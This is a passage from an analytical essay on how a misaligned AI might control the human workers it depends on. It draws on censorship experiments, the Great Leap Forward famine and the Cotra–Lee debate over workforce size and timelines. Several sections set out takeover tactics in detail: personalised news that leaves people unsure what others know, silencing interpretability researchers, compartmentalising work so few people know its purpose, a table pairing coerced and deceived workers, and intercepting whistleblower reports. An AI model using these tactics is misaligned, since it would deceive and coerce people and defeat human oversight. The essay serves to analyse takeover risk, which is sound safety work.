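Censorship can also work because people don't try to get around it. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, giving some of them free tools to bypass internet censorship for 18 months. Nearly half never used the tools, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

Some students were also encouraged, including with rewards, to visit these sites for four months. They kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that students had ignored uncensored news more because they underestimated its value than because they feared punishment.

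The reading made them more pessimistic about China's economy, more skeptical of the government and more likely to want changes in its institutions. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research center, reports that they were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. But they were no more likely to plan to protest.

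This result fits the idea that people need more than private knowledge to refuse together. Each student had learned something but had no sign that the rest of the campus had learned it too. The news also spread little between students. When one student actively read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Fear of punishment may also explain why the students became no more likely to plan to protest, so the experiment can't show how much the lack of common knowledge contributed.

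The students preferred to leave. An AI that needed engineers would be harmed if they all left, even if they left one by one without organizing. So controlling information protects an AI best when its workers have nowhere better to go, or don't know of anywhere better.

In Chen and Yang's simulations, censorship could survive if many more students got free access, but not if they were all encouraged to use it as well. An AI that people rely on for news would be well placed to keep their curiosity low by answering their questions pleasantly and never suggesting they look elsewhere.

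### What censorship costs a ruler

Rulers who silence people also lose the information those people could have given them. One example is the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign that began in 1958 to force rapid growth in farming and industry. Local officials feared punishment for poor harvests, so they reported enormous ones, and the state used these reports to decide how much grain to take from villages. After Mao Zedong dismissed the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticizing the campaign in 1959, officials became even more reluctant to report bad news. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 15 million to more than 40 million.

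Guriev and Treisman cite research on milder forms of the same problem, which finds that the censorship rulers need to prevent joint action can deprive them of useful information. They also point out that rulers can't easily hide a recession from people who have lost their jobs or had their pay cut. Russian officials, for example, have often admitted bad economic news and blamed it on foreign enemies.

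These harms don't necessarily bring a ruler down, because people can notice falling living standards and still be unable to act together against them. Starving villagers in 1960 knew they were starving, and many must have known that their neighbors were too, but the Communist Party stayed in power. Distance, hunger, propaganda and the threat of force made a joint revolt very hard.

However, the famine did ruin output, and that would matter more to an AI that depends on people than it did to Mao, who only needed to stay in office. An AI that made the same mistake in a country full of chip plants would lose a lot.

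### An AI with its own sensors

An AI might not make that mistake. Mao's government relied on frightened officials to count the grain, but an AI could check satellite pictures of the fields, weigh the sacks and read electricity meters. Where sensors can measure something directly, an AI would lose much less information by silencing people than a human ruler would.

Sensors can't show what workers think, or what an engineer suspects is wrong with a machine. A human ruler can learn such things by letting people complain in a newspaper. But if the newspaper reports a shortage, all its readers learn about it too, and they know that the other readers have. An AI could avoid this by talking to each person separately. If a technician told her AI assistant that the new foreman was dangerous, the AI could thank her and replace the foreman without her colleagues learning that she had complained, or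 how many others had.

This would work only while people were frank with the assistant. If they suspected it was gathering evidence against them, they would tell it only what seemed safe to say, and the AI could end up as misinformed about its workers as the Shah was about his subjects.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which such private channels are normal. People would get much of their news and entertainment through AI systems that select, interpret and personalize it, and would have AIs as coworkers, advisors, therapists and romantic partners. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behavior, which might make it harder for people to coordinate. They also argue that a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put pressure on anyone.

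This argument is about the future and includes no measurements of how AI affects joint action. But controlled information could stop people from refusing together even without lies, by leaving them unsure what others know. A viewer of a popular television program knows that millions of others have seen the same thing. A technician who gets a personal news summary from her AI can't tell whether her colleagues have also read about yesterday's accident, even if everything in the summary is true.

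Even this AI would face some limits. It couldn't hide a blackout from only some of the people on a street, and everyone who stepped outside would see their neighbors there too. It could give each person a different explanation, so that they all knew the power had failed but not whether the others blamed the AI. But it would have to do this before they started talking to each other.

People who work together have to talk to each other. A crew that has to improvise while repairing a turbine can't do it well through separate earpieces, and any channel they use to discuss the repair can also be used to discuss their employer. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) reports that a person's place in a social network, including how closely her contacts are connected to each other, strongly indicates how well she will do in tasks that need common knowledge. An AI could break up close-knit crews by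 changing their shifts, but the repairs would probably be worse. So skilled teams, which would be the hardest for an AI to replace, may also be the hardest to keep from refusing together.

People also sometimes act as if they have common knowledge when they don't. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, participants often overestimated how much people knew about what others knew. Workers who made this mistake might strike because of a rumor. That could defeat an AI's filtering of information, or it could expose the boldest workers before enough others were ready to join them.

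### Poverty and loss of control

All of this concerns people with a grievance. A worker can tell without a newspaper that her wages buy less food than last year, and she can see her neighbors queuing with her. An AI that impoverished people could mislead them about the cause and keep them from organizing, but it could hardly convince them that they had enough to eat.

Loss of control is different because people may never experience it directly. A turbine operator's day stays the same if an AI gains the power to override the government but doesn't use it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of their scenario in which people keep considerable wealth while losing influence over the economy and the state. The apparent prosperity could hide this shift in power, since growth is fast, crime is low and public services work well. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI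 systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

The earlier numbers show how much easier this is to hide. People who knew that their ruler blocked every warning put the chance that the ruler was competent at only 25% after a bad year, but they would put it at about 67% after a good one. And if only five of the 100 technicians at the power plant were unhappy, the AI would not need to hide their colleagues' opinions from them, because an open vote would show the five how few they were.

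The AI would still have to silence the few people who could discover who was in charge, such as researchers who study how AI systems work internally. In Guriev and Treisman's model, economic growth eventually undermines a deceptive ruler by enlarging the educated class, as they think happened in Taiwan. Growth may not undermine a deceptive AI in the same way, because a better-educated public still couldn't tell from its own experience who controls the computers.

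People would have no reason to organize while times were good. If the AI later began to take more, it might by then control the messages they needed in order to organize.

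## How many people an AI would have to control, and for how long

It is much easier to fool or frighten a thousand people for a year than ten million people for fifty years. So the danger from a misaligned AI depends partly on how many workers it needs and how soon it can replace them. Cotra and Lee disagree about both.

### A thousand people or tens of millions

In their debate, Cotra asked about an AI population that a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces could sustain. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand human bodies were enough, he said, the AI could manage with robots that broke down every week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them.

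Cotra imagined thousands of people working alongside millions of robots. The people would do only the odd jobs left over, like workers in almost fully automated factories who pick things up and put them down. Lee still thought thousands was too low. He argued that a robot might do 99% of a job, but somebody has to be at each scattered site to do the other 1%. He wasn't sure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

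Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. If it needs 30 million and machines took over 99% of their work, the rest would occupy 300,000 people. To get down to 3,000, machines would have to do 99.99% of it. Distance would raise these numbers, since a mine that needs a person for one hour a week still needs somebody living nearby. Growth would raise them too, because ten times as many data centers would need ten times as many people at the same level of automation.

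*The AI industrial explosion*, a series of essays on LessWrong, uses American data on occupations to estimate what this work involves. It considers an economy that makes only robots, chips, and whatever they require. More than half of the labor in that economy is either unnecessary or can be done without a body. Another 6% is operating machines such as cranes, and 8% is inspecting things or reading instruments. The remaining 33% requires moving around and using hands. About half of this manual work happens in factories, a third outdoors, and the rest in maintenance and repair, which is especially hard to automate. The essay's guess is that today's robots would fail at a few percent of all tasks, such as plugging in cables by touch behind a panel, even if human-level AI controlled them. Three percent of 30 million people is 900,000. These estimates support both Cotra's view that machines could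 soon do most of the work and Lee's view that thousands of people would not be enough.

Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with such an arrangement, but how much their refusal would matter depends on how many people the AI needs. If only one person in a thousand were willing, that would still be about 8 million people worldwide. An AI that needed thousands of people could rely on them and ignore everyone else, but one that needed tens of millions could not. Few of the willing would also live near a mine where they were needed. Heninger's point that it is hard to win everyone's cooperation likewise matters less as the number of people needed falls. Cotra says that once it is down to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors become very important.

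A workforce spread across the world would be very hard to guard, though some workers might not need guarding, such as miners in Chile who already sell copper to anyone who pays.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of it within 20 years at less than 10%. His median guess is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. He thinks AI could run a society through willing people with earpieces "a decade or longer" before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost. Cotra gave no date for the earpiece stage.

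Lee's pessimism about robots comes from writing about them. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't. The self-driving company Waymo had software that handled 99% of cases about ten years ago, but making it reliable enough took much longer than people could have predicted. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between the first really capable humanoid robot and the hundred million or more that would be needed. These robots would have to be cheap and easy to repair, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals itself after minor injuries.

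Cotra thinks robots are limited more by the AI that controls them than by their bodies, so better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. She also expects a lot of money to go into automating chip plants, because they can't keep up with demand. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once it was possible. She doesn't rule out a route without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work that produces tiny self-replicating machines.

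According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), some of Cotra's January predictions were already starting to come true by March 2026, and she wrote that she had underestimated AI again. This is good evidence for the software part of her argument, but weaker evidence against Lee, whose doubts are mostly about hardware.

### Coached by phone

Daniel Kokotajlo expects the change to be much faster. He used to work at OpenAI and co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which misaligned AI ends up killing everyone. In September 2025 he described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how superintelligent AI might get its first factories built. Its owners would pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. They could hire people who knew nothing about construction, because the AI would watch through the workers' phones and tell them where each part went.

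These people would help turn car factories into robot factories, and robots would then take over most of the work. In AI 2027, this transformation takes about a year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues got this figure by looking at how fast countries converted their economies in the Second World War and guessing that superintelligent managers would be about five times faster. Nobody can check that guess, as Kokotajlo more or less admits.

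Coaching could also reduce the number of people an AI needed. *The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, and its summary suggests this could happen within a few years. Workers would become about twice as productive, better-run organizations would triple output again, and additional workers would account for the rest. If the first two gains raised output per worker about sixfold, work that now takes 30 million people would take about 5 million.

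Kokotajlo's workers get paid, perhaps very well given such gains in output. But coaching weakens the AI's reason to look after any one of them. Suppose healthcare costs $5,000 a year per worker and lowers the chance of losing her to illness that year by 10 percentage points. It is worth providing only if replacing her would cost more than $50,000. Replacing an engineer with years of experience at a chip plant would cost well over that, but replacing a coached worker would cost less, because anyone with a phone could quickly take over the job. Coached workers could still quit or strike, but they have no rare knowledge to withhold.

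### How long a secret lasts

Suppose that everyone who knows what the AI is doing has a chance p of exposing it in any given year, and that each acts independently. If n people know, the secret survives for t years with probability

(1 − p)^(nt).

The table shows the results if p is 0.1%, so that on average one informed person in a thousand exposes the scheme each year.

| People who know | Secret survives one year | Secret survives ten years |
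|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | practically never |

A secret kept by a hundred people for ten years is as likely to leak as one kept by a thousand people for one year. So even an AI that needed only a thousand people could not tell them all the truth and expect it to stay secret for long. An AI that needed tens of millions would have to hide the truth from nearly all of them, or be powerful enough that it would not matter who knew.

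The AI is much more likely to keep its secret if it splits up the work so that few people know what it is for. If it needs 10,000 people but only 100 of them know the purpose, the chance that the secret survives a year rises from under 0.01% to about 90%. Some of the others might still figure it out. If each of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so and raising the alarm during the year, the chance that the secret survives falls to about 82%.

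Threats can also help an AI keep a secret. If they cut each person's yearly chance of talking to 0.01%, a secret that 10,000 people know has a 37% chance of surviving a year. But threats make some people angry, and it takes only one person to expose the scheme. If 1,000 people know, threats might make 990 of them ten times less likely to talk but anger the other ten enough that each has a 10% chance of talking. The secret would then have about a 32% chance of surviving the year, slightly lower than if the AI had threatened nobody.

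People don't decide independently, either. Perhaps there is a 50% chance that everyone thinks reporting is hopeless and nobody talks, and a 50% chance that each person has a 0.2% chance of talking. The average is still 0.1%, but a secret known to 10,000 people now has about a 50% chance of surviving a year. An AI that controlled what its workers heard could try to keep them all feeling hopeless. If it failed, about 20 of them would come forward in the same year, and 20 witnesses would be hard to dismiss as cranks. One person's disclosure might also encourage others, as the first open complaint does in Kuran's model.

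Someone also has to receive the warning and believe it. An AI that could intercept or discredit nine reports in ten would reduce its risk of exposure about as much as if everyone were ten times less likely to talk. So the simple calculation probably exaggerates the danger to an AI that already controls communications. It is more accurate for the early stages of a takeover, when a worker can still phone a journalist and investigators can still shut the AI down.

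### One workforce, several methods

An AI would not have to choose one method for everybody. Suppose it needs a million people and manages them as follows.

| Group | Number | Work | What keeps them working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1,000 | Finding faults in chip plants, restoring power after blackouts | High pay and interesting problems |
| Coerced workers | 50,000 | Assembling parts and laying cable to instructions | Guards and threats |
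| Deceived workers | 949,000 | Running power plants, mines and shipping | Normal wages from ordinary companies |

Only 100 of the specialists know that they work for a misaligned AI. The coerced workers blame a criminal gang, and their guards, who are among the deceived, think they work for a private prison company. Suppose each of the 100 has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the AI in any given year, each coerced worker one in 500,000, and everyone else one in 10 million. The secret then has about a 74% chance of lasting one year, but only about a 5% chance of lasting ten. The 100 who know are as likely to expose the AI as all 50,000 coerced workers together, so the AI would do better to tell nobody if it could still get the specialists' help.

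These numbers are invented, but the arrangement fits the evidence on skilled work under coercion, which suggests that threats work best where the results are easy to check. Under this arrangement, the AI's need for people would protect some of them more than others.

The AI has good reason to keep the specialists happy, because they could deliberately do poor work in jobs it can't check. It has reason to feed the coerced workers and treat their illnesses only as long as this takes fewer resources than replacing them. The deceived workers live as well as their employers and governments allow, and the AI doesn't interfere because that could raise suspicion. If it later became strong enough to survive discovery, it could start coercing many of them, even if it still needed just as many people.

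The million workers would also need farmers, doctors and others to support them. *The AI industrial explosion* leaves out such jobs because an economy that exists only to build robots doesn't need them, but one that still uses human workers does. Suppose each worker needs one support worker and, to keep these 2 million people working, the AI must also look after three relatives of each. That makes 8 million people, or about 0.1% of humanity. If the AI needed 30 million workers, the same calculation would give 240 million people, or 3%.

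This estimate may be too low, because modern supply chains depend on many people who are easy to overlook, and a famine or war elsewhere could cut off something the AI needs. Workers might also refuse to help an AI if they learned that it had let strangers starve. But the AI would have a direct reason to care how most people live only if it needed far more workers than even Lee's tens of millions.

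### Paying ants to sweep the floor

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that any of these people would be useful for long. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In chess, a person and an AI together play better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds more varied than people. They think optimists start with an outcome they would like and then invent reasons for the AI to want it.

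Chess is a weak guide to jobs like replacing a cable, because moving chess pieces is easy. Yudkowsky addressed physical work more directly on the podcast Bankless. He imagined AIs as a civilization of a billion geniuses who think 10,000 times faster than people. He said many humans would willingly do physical work for them, but the AIs would find humans "glacially slow" and want something faster. At that speed, waiting an hour for someone to fix a pump would feel like waiting more than a year. The AI would therefore have a strong motive to replace people quickly, but it might not be able to do so.

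Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts argues that people could stay useful for longer. She responds to the common claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants by pointing out that ants could do a lot for us, such as cleaning pipes or chasing away other insects. A million ants eat about $3 worth of food a day, and she guesses they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, much less than a human cleaner would charge. We can't take this work by force, and she thinks we don't buy it because we can't tell the ants what we want, whereas an AI could tell us what it wants. Grace accepts that AI will probably do everything better than people eventually, but she thinks people might have niche uses for a while, even after AI has become very powerful.

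Yudkowsky replied that we would still trade with the ants only if we couldn't make something that did the same job with fewer resources. We might build a machine, or breed ants that ate less and demanded a smaller share. He thinks some technology could do any human task more efficiently, so he doesn't expect a superintelligence to have a selfish reason to trade with us.

Yudkowsky's reply is strong about the long run, when the AI has that technology. Grace is more persuasive about the time before that, when robots still can't do everything. But even then, being useful doesn't guarantee good pay. Grace's ants get $5 instead of $3 because they could forage for themselves and need a reason to sweep the floor instead. If someone fenced off the garden, they might sweep for $3. An AI could also try to persuade or deceive people into demanding less, which would be a quicker human equivalent of the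 breeding in Yudkowsky's reply.

Economists' usual reason for hope, comparative advantage, has the same weakness. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the theory shows who should do which task to produce the most, but doesn't imply that everyone's wage will be enough to live on. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the theory never guaranteed horses would stay out of glue factories once cars arrived. In a later review of that post, its author adds that nobody has to trade with people they can rob or force to work. People whom an AI could force to work might therefore lose their protection while they were still useful, rather than afterward, as horses did.

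### Losing protection before the robots arrive

Kokotajlo, much like Kulveit and colleagues, thinks people lose protection once machines can do their jobs. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he warned that governments will have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed."

Manipulation could end the protection people get from being needed, even before robots can replace them. To get good work without sharing the gains, an AI might have to control people's messages, check their work, or close off their alternatives. Software could do much of this without robots, and it might come to write work orders that sound like the boss's. AI software has also been advancing faster than robots have.

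Suppose an AI became able to manage people in this way in 2030. If Cotra is right and it can replace them by 2036, they would work without protection for six years. If it has to wait until 2076, Lee's median forecast, they would do so for 46 years. The longer wait would also give them more time to discover the truth. If 100 people knew the secret and each had a 0.1% chance of exposing it every year, the secret would have about a 55% chance of lasting six years but only a 1% chance of lasting 46. An AI that expected to depend on people for decades would therefore have to keep almost everyone ignorant or become strong enough to rule openly. If it could do neither, Lee's forecast would be the safer one, because the AI would need people for longer.

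To tell whether self-sufficient AI is getting closer, Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their abilities, and what they cost to buy and repair. Cotra would also like a detailed map of how many people AI production needs at each step, and would track that number over time. That would be more useful than counting robots alone, because it would show when an AI needed so few people that a secret group would be enough. But it wouldn't show whether those people could refuse. Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before adopting safeguards.

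Suppose a chip plant has 1,000 workers and 200 robots in both 2030 and 2032. Between those years, its owners and the other chip firms in the region hand over hiring, work schedules and staff messages to an AI. In 2030, an engineer who distrusted her instructions could phone whoever wrote them, ask her colleagues about them, or apply for a job at another plant nearby. By 2032, the AI writes her instructions, decides which of her messages arrive, and reads her job applications. The plant still needs her as much as it did in 2030, and a count of its robots would not show that the AI now controls these options.
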